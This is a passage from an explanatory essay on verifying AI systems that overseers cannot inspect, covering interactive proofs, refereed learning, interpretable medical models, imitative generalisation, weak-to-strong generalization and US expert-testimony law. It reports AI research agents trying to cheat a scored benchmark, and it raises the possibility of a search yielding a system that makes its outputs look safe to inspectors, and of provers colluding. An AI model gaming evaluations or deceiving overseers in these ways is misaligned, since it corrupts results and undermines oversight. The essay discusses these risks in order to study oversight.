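| Checking, Bun and colleagues | √d/ε² | 10 million |

At this tolerance, the first protocol's guarantee requires far more data than learning the rule from scratch. The newest protocol needs a thousandth as much data as learning does, but Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover already knows exactly how the cases are distributed, which makes its task easier.

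Nobody can improve much on the last row. Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every class with VC dimension d, a verifier who gets only random labelled cases, and must handle any mixture of them, needs at least on the order of √d/ε² cases. They consider d cases that the class can label in every possible way. Every rule has a loss of 50% if the labels are coin tosses, but the best rule has a loss of 50% minus ε if the labels are slightly predictable. The verifier has to tell these situations apart to know whether a rule with a 50% loss is the best available, which takes about √d/ε² cases.

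For some classes of rules, checking takes almost as much data as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one in which every rule labels exactly half of all possible cases safe. Suppose every compound is toxic. The best rule is then the one that wrongly labels the rarest half safe, so the verifier has to find out which compounds are rare. That takes on the order of d cases, whatever the prover does to help.

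### Hiding known answers among the questions

Labels are often the expensive part of a dataset. A laboratory can easily list a million untested compounds, but it has to pay to test each one. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that if unlabelled cases are free, the verifier needs only about 1/ε labelled ones for any finite class, however flexible.

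The verifier hides the labels on the labelled cases, mixes these cases into a large batch of unlabelled ones, and asks the prover to label everything. The prover can't tell which answers the verifier already knows. If the prover mislabels 1% of the batch, the verifier will catch it about 95% of the time with 300 hidden cases. If the prover passes, the verifier can treat nearly all the batch's labels as correct and use them to check the proposed rule. This is consistent with Mutreja and Shafer's limit, which applies when every case the verifier draws comes with its label.

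Using fewer labels requires more computing. In Gur and colleagues' protocol, even an honest prover may need unlimited computing power, because it has to prove that no other rule in the class fits the batch better. In an earlier version by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover's work is manageable, but the verifier has to find the best rule for the batch on its own, which could take exponential time.

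Hidden answers can also help a verifier who can't choose which cases to test. Some patterns are very hard to learn from random cases but easy to learn if you can test any case. For a broad set of rules that includes decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier send the prover a carefully chosen list of cases, including some whose answers the verifier already knows. With the prover's help, the verifier can then learn a good rule even though it collected only random cases.

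### Two rival provers

An overseer choosing between two screening AIs only needs to know which has the lower loss, not what the best possible loss is. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) show in *Refereed Learning* that the overseer can find this out with very little data by questioning two competing provers, provided at least one is honest.

Suppose two companies each want to sell an AI that predicts whether compounds are toxic. The overseer draws 10,000 compounds at random and asks both companies what each AI predicts for every compound and whether the compound is actually toxic. If the companies disagree, the overseer picks one disagreement and settles it by running the relevant AI or testing the compound. The overseer then accepts the rest of the answers from the company that was right and chooses the AI with fewer errors.

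If the companies agree on everything, all the answers must be true, because one company is honest. If they disagree, one check is enough to identify the liar. Without the companies' help, estimating the AIs' losses to within about one percentage point would take on the order of 10,000 laboratory tests.

The honest company doesn't need to test all 10,000 compounds either, because only compounds on which the AIs disagree can show which one is better. Suppose the overseer will accept an AI whose loss is at most

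(1 + ε) × the better AI's loss + η

With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the overseer draws about 10,100 compounds. The companies run both AIs on all of them but report laboratory results for only about 101. These figures again ignore constant factors.

Random sampling doesn't work when both AIs are nearly perfect. If they disagree on one compound in a billion, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain no disagreements. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a method much like the one Alice and Bob used to count primes. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features describe each compound, giving about a trillion possible compounds. One company states how many of these the AIs disagree on. If the other company disputes the total, the two companies keep halving the list until, after 40 rounds, they reach a single compound. The overseer can then run both AIs on that compound.

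The overseer can then draw disagreements at random. To find the 312th disagreement on the list, for example, the overseer asks a company for it, confirms that the AIs disagree on that compound, and uses the counting method to check that exactly 311 disagreements come before it. A fairly small random sample is enough to show which AI is right more often.

This method chooses an AI whose loss is at most 1 + ε times the better AI's, except for a small chance of failure that the overseer can set in advance. If some errors are worse than others, as when an AI predicts a dose, the factor is 3 + ε. The overseer still checks only one answer personally. To be this precise with a single prover, the overseer would have to know the truth for almost every possible compound.

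### The cost of that precision

The overseer must be able to test any compound they choose and look up how common each one is. Canetti and colleagues prove that without both abilities, the overseer needs at least on the order of 1/η random samples, which is a million if η is one in a million. A dishonest company can claim that the worse AI is never wrong, and the overseer can't refute this without finding a compound that AI gets wrong.

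The companies may also be unable to count every disagreement, because they may have to run both AIs on every possible compound, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of compounds. Canetti and colleagues prove that, even if the companies can inspect how the AIs work, a general shortcut would also solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. Some pairs of AIs are easier to compare. If each AI uses only ten known features out of 1,000, at most 20 features matter, and the companies need to check only about a million combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

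The companies only report facts that somebody could look up or test, so the overseer doesn't need an explanation of either AI and doesn't have to judge arguments, as they would in a debate. Refereed learning can therefore compare two tacit skills as easily as two written rules.

However, the honest company's records also have to be accurate. Suppose it makes one mistake in recording 10,000 laboratory results, and the overseer happens to check the compound with the wrong result. The overseer would then reject the honest company and believe everything the other one had reported. When results are noisy, I think it is safer to settle several disagreements before deciding which company to trust.

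Canetti and colleagues suggest that the method should still work even if neither company is committed to honesty, as long as their interests conflict. They point out that a related protocol already gives competing parties a reason to tell the truth in commercial use. But two companies might both benefit from hiding the same danger, or rely on the same faulty records. They would then agree on false answers, and the overseer would have no disagreement to check. Testing some of the agreed answers at random would help, but it could take hundreds of tests instead of one.

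### Certificates that anyone can check

So far, a prover has had to work with each verifier separately. A company with thousands of customers might refuse to do this, and one customer's successful check may mean little to another whose cases are different. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate that a company publishes once and any customer can check against their own data.

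The method applies to algorithms that learn by estimating a series of averages from data. An algorithm might estimate the share of compounds with a certain ring that are toxic and, if the share is high, do the same for compounds that have both the ring and a chlorine atom. Because each result influences the choice of the next average, reusing the same data can produce false patterns, for the same reason that searching weakens a finding. With the best methods of avoiding this, the number of cases needed grows with √k, where k is the number of averages estimated.

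The company publishes the learned rule along with every question and answer. The customer reruns the algorithm with the published answers to confirm that it produces the same questions and the same rule, then checks all the answers against their own data. Because the questions are already fixed, the number of cases needed for this check grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. For a million questions, with answers accurate to within 0.01, learning takes about 10 million cases and checking about 140,000, ignoring constant and some logarithmic factors.

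If the answers match closely enough, the rule is as valid for this customer as one the algorithm could have learned from the customer's own data, even if the company's data came from a different population. The certificate therefore offers some protection against distribution shift. A hospital whose patients are older than those in the company's data doesn't have to guess whether the difference matters. If the answers don't match, the hospital should reject the certificate, though the company may have been honest about its own patients.

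The customer saves data but not computation, because they must rerun the whole algorithm. Ngo and Kim also prove that some classes cannot be verified quickly within their framework. Their general result covers algorithms that draw new random numbers at only a few points, whereas developers usually train neural networks on a fresh random selection of data at every step. The certificates are therefore not yet a practical way to check a large AI model.

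### What a verified rule can still get wrong

A verifier can follow any of these protocols correctly and still approve a rule that fails in use because of distribution shift. Ngo and Kim's certificates let customers use their own cases, but no customer has labelled data about compounds that nobody has made yet. The verifier also needs ground truth for at least a few cases, and there may be none yet for liver damage that develops slowly.

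Even with perfect data, a rule can be close to the best in its class and still be inaccurate. If fat solubility has little to do with toxicity, the best cutoff will still be wrong about many compounds. The classes with efficient protocols, such as sets of ranges or decision trees, are also much simpler than the networks in modern AI. For algorithms that don't reliably find the best rule, Mutreja and Shafer suggest that the verifier instead check that the result is about as good as a particular algorithm would be expected to produce. This is useful if the overseer already has a reason to trust that algorithm.

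A rule can also have a low loss and still make the errors that matter most. When few compounds are toxic, a rule that calls every compound safe is rarely wrong, but it misses every toxic one. The overseer can measure the error rate separately for toxic compounds, but that rate is still an average, so it doesn't show whether the AI is right about the particular drug a patient is about to take.

Goldwasser and others proposed self-proving models in 2024 to give users a guarantee about individual answers. Developers train the model to give a proof with each answer, and a separate, trusted program checks the proof. The program almost never accepts a wrong answer to any question, even from a model designed to fool it. The model may fail to prove some correct answers, but the user can tell when a proof has failed.

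Researchers demonstrated the idea by training a model to find the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The model can prove this by supplying the numbers −3 and 7, because 1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, so it can't be larger than 21. A program checking the answer only has to do this sum and confirm that 21 divides both numbers.

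This works because mathematicians know what would prove such an answer correct. Nobody yet knows what a program could look for in a compound's structure to prove that it damages the liver, so developers can't train the screening AI to prove that its flags are correct. For now, finding out whether a particular compound damages the liver requires testing it.

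## Turning a learned pattern into something people can judge

A blind test or an interactive proof can show how often an AI is right without revealing what pattern it has learned. In medicine, some people want to see the pattern before anyone relies on it, while others think more patients would die if this were required.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and still aren't sure how it works.

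Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Drug developers try to choose drugs based on what they know about a disease, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

London concludes that it is a mistake to prefer a less accurate AI because people can understand it. An AI that misses more disease harms patients, however good its explanations are. London recommends that regulators limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

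Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend understandable systems against the charge that putting them first is a "lethal prejudice". A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

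### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model consisted of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care was very effective. Suppose 5% of them died in intensive care, but 25% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% is right as long as hospitals keep sending these patients to intensive care. If a hospital relies on the prediction to send them home instead, 25% of them will die.

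Doctors learned that aspirin relieves pain by giving it to people, so their evidence came from the same treatment they planned to use. The pneumonia records showed what happened to asthmatic patients in intensive care, but the hospitals wanted to know what would happen without it. A blind test on more records from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because most of the asthmatic patients in those records would have had intensive care too.

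London replies that the model correctly predicted the risk of dying under standard care, and that a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* likewise describes the pattern as "not necessarily right or wrong", because that depends on what people use it for. London proposes testing each use in a trial against ordinary care. Such a trial would have shown whether the use was safe, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home, whereas people who read the rule saw the danger before anyone got hurt.

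The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. The researchers knew how to correct a network for asthma, but not what else it might have learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix this by changing the weight for asthma.

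Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues built a readable model that gave up little accuracy. It has a graph for each of 46 facts about a patient, showing how the fact raises or lowers the risk, and ten more for pairs of facts. To make a prediction, it adds up the scores:

log odds of death = baseline + sum of the scores from the 56 graphs

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises a 10% chance of dying to about 23%. On 4,352 test patients, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for logistic regression and 0.85 for two methods that are harder to read.

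The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because patients with these conditions, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor who distrusts one of these graphs can delete or redraw it.

However, a non-expert can read the asthma graph as easily as a doctor and still see nothing wrong with it, because spotting the problem takes medical knowledge. Even experts may not be able to explain a graph. The model's risk score jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or a flaw in the model. They also warn that it is tempting to read the correlations in the graphs as causes. Some models also have too many graphs to read. A second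 model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms.

Records of liver damage could mislead an AI in a similar way. If doctors suspect that a type of drug harms the liver, they may test patients' blood often and stop the drug at the first sign of trouble. Few of those patients will suffer serious damage, so an AI that learns from their records may conclude that the drug is safe to take without monitoring.

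### Searching for instructions that people can use

Caruana and colleagues' graphs are readable because each one describes something that already has a name, such as age or temperature. A photograph or a molecule doesn't come with a short list of named facts that determine how to classify it. In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a more general way to get learned knowledge into a form people can use. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version.

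In ordinary training, developers can train an AI only on questions whose answers people can give or check, so the AI may learn to give the answer a person would, even when it could give a better one. Barnes's proposal aims to get the answers people would give if they had learned from all the data the AI has seen.

In Barnes's example, people who can't identify every dog breed have to label photos of dogs by breed. They have one set of labelled photos, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and a new set without labels, in which some of the huskies are on grass. An AI trained on the first set might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it might learn that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half has many white pixels. Both rules fit the labelled photos equally well, but the second fails when a husky is on grass.

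Imitative generalisation chooses between them in five steps:

1. Write a candidate set of instructions, z, for labelling the photos.
2. Ask people how plausible z is.
3. Ask people to label the known photos using z, and record the probability they give to each correct label.
4. Search for the z with the best combined score.
5. Have people use that z to label the new photos.

The score in the fourth step is

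score(z) = log prior(z) + log likelihood of the known labels given z

The prior is how plausible people find z, and the likelihood is the probability that people using z would give to all the correct labels together. This is Bayesian updating, except that people supply both judgements.

Suppose there are 100 known photos of huskies, and people following a rule that fits give each correct label a probability of 95%. The figures for plausibility are also invented:

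| Instructions for recognizing a husky | Prior | Log prior | Log likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Many white pixels in the bottom half of the photo | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −5.1 | −16.6 |
| A small dog with short legs | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −299.6 | −304.2 |

The first rule is better than the second because people find it more plausible. The third is as plausible as the first, but people who follow it assign each correct label a probability of only 5%.

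People can't judge every set of instructions, z, that a search might try, so the developers train models to imitate people's judgements. They keep collecting new judgements during the search so that the models don't have to predict judgements of instructions unlike any in their training data. After the fifth step, another model learns from people's labels for some of the new photos, then labels the rest.

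### Why this is more than asking for a story

A model can give a plausible account of its answer that omits what actually influenced it. Such an account only has to convince the reader, whereas z has to enable people to get the known labels right. People then use z, rather than the AI that found it, to label the new photos, including the huskies on grass, so it doesn't matter whether some network was counting white pixels undetected.

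An overseer can also test z without knowing how anyone found it, by giving it to people along with labelled photos that weren't used in the search. This would catch a z that only listed the right answer for each known photo, because it would fit those photos perfectly but be useless on new ones.

The method would also help with the pneumonia records. Both "asthma lowers the risk of death" and "asthma raises the risk, but hospitals give asthmatic patients intensive care, which lowers it" are instructions that fit the records. Doctors would find the second far more plausible. Someone using the second instruction would predict that an asthmatic patient is in danger at home, although the records contain little evidence about such patients.

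### Where the instructions may fail

The method relies most on people's sense of what is plausible when the data fit competing rules equally well. In the husky example, people find the sensible rule 1,000 times more plausible than the pixel rule. Three photos that fit only the pixel rule would outweigh that if people using the pixel rule gave each correct label a 95% probability and people using the sensible rule gave it 5%. But if no known photo distinguishes the rules, the method favours the more plausible one, even if it is false. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy also found their theory plausible. An overseer with no knowledge of chemistry would have to rely on chemists to judge which instructions for spotting toxic compounds are plausible.

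Some skills may be impossible to teach through instructions. Barnes admits that explaining how to recognize dog breeds is probably much harder than teaching it with examples, and that looking for features one can name may not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition. Dogs are also an easy case, because people are good at seeing. It is much less clear how to write instructions that would let a person predict how a protein folds.

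If z contained everything a capable AI knew, it would be far too long to read. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help people find the parts they need. Relying on those methods would bring back their difficulty with knowledge that can't be divided into steps.

The search is hard. Developers train a neural network by making many small changes to its numbers, each in the direction that improves its score. They can't improve a page of text this way, because changing a word doesn't show which word to change next. Barnes suggests having people propose instructions and training a model to imitate how they do it.

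z could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photos. With written instructions, they would have to go through each image pixel by pixel, but with an annotated network they could check whether the parts for a fluffy coat and pointed ears were active. People could then use some of the AI's tacit skill without putting all of it into words.

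But the notes may be wrong. Labelling the snow detector a husky detector wouldn't make the network any less accurate on the known photos. If the detector was correctly marked "snow", and only then, people might notice that it could trigger the part marked "husky" without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat. Accurate notes may also be hardest to write for the parts that matter most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays chess as well as a grandmaster. The network's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play.

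A reader of Christiano's proposal suggested that the search could produce something with aims of its own, which would then have a reason to make z look safe to whoever inspected it.

Barnes reports no experiments and describes imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later account, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan, and also discusses problems Irving raised.

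### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Barnes compares imitative generalisation with microscope AI, in which researchers train a network and then try to extract what it has learned for people to use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person.

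The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero computes as it considers a position. When AlphaZero plans ahead, it prefers one sequence of moves to others. They searched for a direction in those numbers along which the preferred sequence consistently scored higher, or consistently lower, than the rejected ones. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and illustrated it with puzzles, which were positions where it separated good plans from bad ones.

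Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they looked for concepts they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version had to disagree with the finished program on at least 80% of a concept's puzzles, then improve on unseen puzzles after studying examples. The disagreement requirement alone removed 97.6% of the concepts. Second, they kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from those of human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

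Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn what was left. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or a description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
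|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four players. The grandmasters may also have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because the solutions taught them to look for strange moves in general instead of any particular concept. The test of the earlier version of AlphaZero was fairer. The researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games and found that it learned less from them, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

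In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move was worthwhile because the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. White could then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, and still come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been losing.

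People can follow that plan once they see it, but the concept behind it is harder to define. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, so he may have learned something that nobody has put into words.

The study suggests that some tacit skill can pass from an AI to a person without becoming a rule that anyone can inspect. This would give an overseer a human expert to consult, but the overseer would still have to decide whether to trust that expert. The people who learned from so few examples were also among the best players in the world, and nobody has shown that a novice could do the same.

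### Relying on how the AI generalizes

If a skill can't be written down as instructions, developers could leave it inside the AI and rely on the AI to apply it well. In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weaker supervisor labels examples, and developers train a stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They hope the stronger model will use what it already knows to do better than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts this with scalable oversight, which tries to improve the human supervision.

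Researchers study the problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They measure success by how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully trained strong model the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − teacher)

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap. Burns and colleagues showed that students can surpass their teachers, but *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in later work students still fell short of models trained on correct labels.

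AI agents have since almost closed that gap on one task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a small model to teach a larger one which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' best method worked less reliably on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, performance rose by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

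The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Searching this way makes a finding less trustworthy. Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without using the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found.

In the husky example, if the teacher labels only huskies on snow, the student might learn to recognize the dog or the snow, and an overseer can't tell which from the labels. Imitative generalisation lets people make that choice, but with weak-to-strong generalization the overseer gives it up, and the result depends on what the strong model tends to learn. *Trust Functions* warns that confident but wrong labels can do severe damage under distribution shift, and recommends that the student learn when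 to trust its teacher.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows a related danger with biological data whose labels came from indirect measurements. Models trained on one type of cell still made somewhat useful predictions about another, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.40, but predictions for a different point in time failed. One model that had outperformed others on familiar data had a correlation of only 0.06, and predicting the average every time would have produced smaller errors.

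Researchers can calculate the performance gap recovered only because they have the correct answers, which they hide from the student. The agents that reached 0.97 also relied on those answers, since they used the scores to decide which methods to keep. An overseer who has correct answers for some cases can test the student on them. Without any correct answers, the overseer can't tell whether the student has surpassed its teacher or copied the teacher's mistakes.

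## How courts decide whether to hear an expert

American judges have faced a version of the overseer's problem for more than a century. They must decide whether jurors may hear an expert's opinion, usually without knowing the expert's field. They can't wait for a replication, as scientists can, because a trial has to end. Often nobody will ever learn the correct answer to the question at issue, such as whether a drug caused one child's birth defect.

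When ruling on admissibility, the judge decides whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for jurors to consider, not whether it is true, so an excluded opinion may still be correct. If the judge admits the opinion, the other side can cross-examine the expert or call its own, and the jurors can reject what they hear.

### From general acceptance to testing

For most of the 20th century, many courts used a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted jurors to hear from a psychologist who had concluded from changes in Frye's blood pressure that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and a federal appeals court agreed. It held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can base testimony on it.

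A judge can apply this test without knowing anything about blood pressure, by finding out whether physiologists and psychologists accept the method. But the test excludes a sound new method until its field accepts it, and a field can accept an unsound one. The result may also depend on whom the judge counts as part of the field. People who earn their living from lie detectors would probably have accepted the method sooner than physiologists did.

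In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test in federal courts, though some states, including New York, still use it. The case involved two children with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, a reanalysis of the published data, and similarities between the drug's chemical structure and that of substances known to cause birth defects. The screening AI's flags may also rest on similarities in chemical structure.

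The Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress had enacted in 1975, left no room for general acceptance as the only test. Judges had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and relevant to the case. The Court suggested that they consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
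- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for using it;
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it.

None of these factors is decisive. Testing and error rates suit pattern-based claims best, because people can measure how often a method fails without knowing how it works.

The Court also told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. An expert could therefore cite respectable studies and then draw a conclusion they didn't support, a problem the Court addressed in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer at 37 after working with fluids contaminated by industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts blamed the PCBs, citing a study in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer from his after researchers injected them with massive doses. The experts also cited studies of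 people, but in one of these the researchers had been unwilling to conclude that PCBs were responsible.

The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts. It said a judge doesn't have to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert" (the expert's bare word). It also told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only if the trial judge had abused their discretion, so two judges can reach opposite decisions on the same evidence and both be upheld.

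On its own, the toxicity flag is also an unsupported claim. Good results on a blind test would connect it to data by showing how often similar flags are right.

### The tyre expert

In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court considered an expert who relied on looking and touching. A rear tyre had blown out on Patrick Carmichael's minivan in 1993, killing one passenger and injuring others. The tyre was about five years old and bald in places, with at least two badly repaired punctures. Dennis Carlson, an engineer who had spent ten years at the tyre maker Michelin, nevertheless concluded that the tyre was defective.

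Carlson's reasoning began with a rule. The tread had separated from the body of the tyre. He believed that this usually meant either a defect or a form of misuse called overdeflection, in which a tyre carries too much weight or too little air and overheats. He looked for four signs of misuse:

- more wear at the edges of the tread than in the middle;
- a groove where the tyre had pressed against the wheel;
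- discoloured sidewalls;
- marks on the rim of the wheel.

If Carlson didn't find at least two of the four signs, he blamed a defect. The Carmichaels' tyre showed some trace of all four, but he judged none of the traces significant.

A layperson can follow the rule and count two signs. But someone has to decide how much discolouration counts as a sign, and Carlson did that by sight and touch. His opinion therefore had the form of a stepwise argument, but each step relied on a skill the judge didn't share.

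The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony. An appeals court reversed that decision because it thought *Daubert* applied only to science, while Carlson was relying on experience. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. Rule 702 also covers technical and other specialized knowledge, and the Court saw no clear line between these and science. A judge therefore has to check that any expert's testimony is reliable, but can choose which *Daubert* factors suit the kind of expertise involved.

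The Court accepted that experience can produce real skill, such as that of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. It suggested asking whether others in the field would recognize the tester's preparation as acceptable, and how often an engineer's experience-based method had given wrong results. Testing the perfume tester on a few dozen unlabelled bottles would show how often the tester is wrong.

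The Court did not rule out inspecting tyres by sight and touch, but it asked whether Carlson could make the fine distinctions this tyre required. He couldn't say whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles, or even more than 50,000. He had formed his opinion from photographs and first saw the tyre itself on the morning he gave his pretrial testimony. The Court also found no sign that other experts used his two-of-four rule.

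The mileage question was a clever one for a layperson to ask. If Carlson couldn't tell from the wear roughly how far a tyre had travelled, it is harder to believe that he could tell normal wear from slight misuse. But this evidence is indirect, because people can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one. A fairer test would have been to give him tyres with known histories and ask him which had been misused.

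The Court also said that experts must be as rigorous in the courtroom as they are in their ordinary work, a standard that applies well to AI. For example, a company that normally runs its screening AI 20 times and averages the results shouldn't offer a court the result of a single run.

### Putting experience into words

In 2000, the committee that drafts the evidence rules revised Rule 702 to reflect these decisions, and another amendment took effect in December 2023. Under the current rule, somebody with enough knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an opinion if the party calling them shows that, more likely than not:

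- the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury);
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" was the main addition in 2023. Many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury, as though they affected only how much weight an opinion deserved.

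The phrase describes how sure the judge must be that the requirements are met, not how likely the opinion itself must be to be true. A judge might be certain of the screening AI's error rates and find its method reliable, even if toxic compounds are so rare that most of its flags are wrong. A juror who heard about the flag but not how rare toxic compounds are could easily be misled.

A witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis for the conclusion, and how they have applied it reliably to the facts. These requirements come from an official note from 2000, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts the rules, quotes in its latest work on AI. Under the note, experience alone can sometimes be enough, but a judge must do more than take the expert's word for it.

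These are sensible demands, but a witness with a tacit skill may be unable to meet the first. The nurses who could spot infections in newborns before the blood tests came back couldn't at first describe how they did it, so a strict judge might have excluded them. A less skilled nurse who fluently explained a plausible theory might have done better in court, even if the theory was sincerely held but wrong.

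The second requirement is to show why experience is a sufficient basis for the conclusion. The nurses could have met it if somebody had kept a record of their predictions and the blood tests that followed. The note doesn't say that a record can replace an explanation, but the committee has since considered allowing this for AI.

### Association without a mechanism

Courts have also had to decide what to do when the evidence is a pattern nobody can explain. This often happens when people sue over injuries they blame on a drug or chemical. They usually have to prove both general causation, meaning that the substance can cause this kind of injury in people, and specific causation, meaning that it caused theirs.

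Neither requires a known mechanism. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Daubert*, the case returned to a federal appeals court, which gave the example of 50 people who eat at the same restaurant and all get food poisoning that night. We can infer that something was wrong with the food even if none is left to analyse.

Bendectin was harder because birth defects also occur without it. In 1995, the appeals court held that the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The reason is arithmetic. Relative risk is how many times as common an injury is among people exposed to a substance as among otherwise similar people who weren't. On a simple view,

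share of exposed people's injuries due to the substance = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

Suppose a liver injury affects 10 in 10,000 people who don't take a drug and 15 in 10,000 who do. The relative risk is 1.5. Only five of the 15 injuries are extra, so the chance that the drug caused any particular user's injury is one in three. If the injury affects 25 in 10,000 users instead, the relative risk is 2.5 and the chance is 60%. A claimant in a civil case normally needs a chance above 50%, which requires a relative risk above 2. The families couldn't show a relative risk that high for Bendectin, and they lost again.

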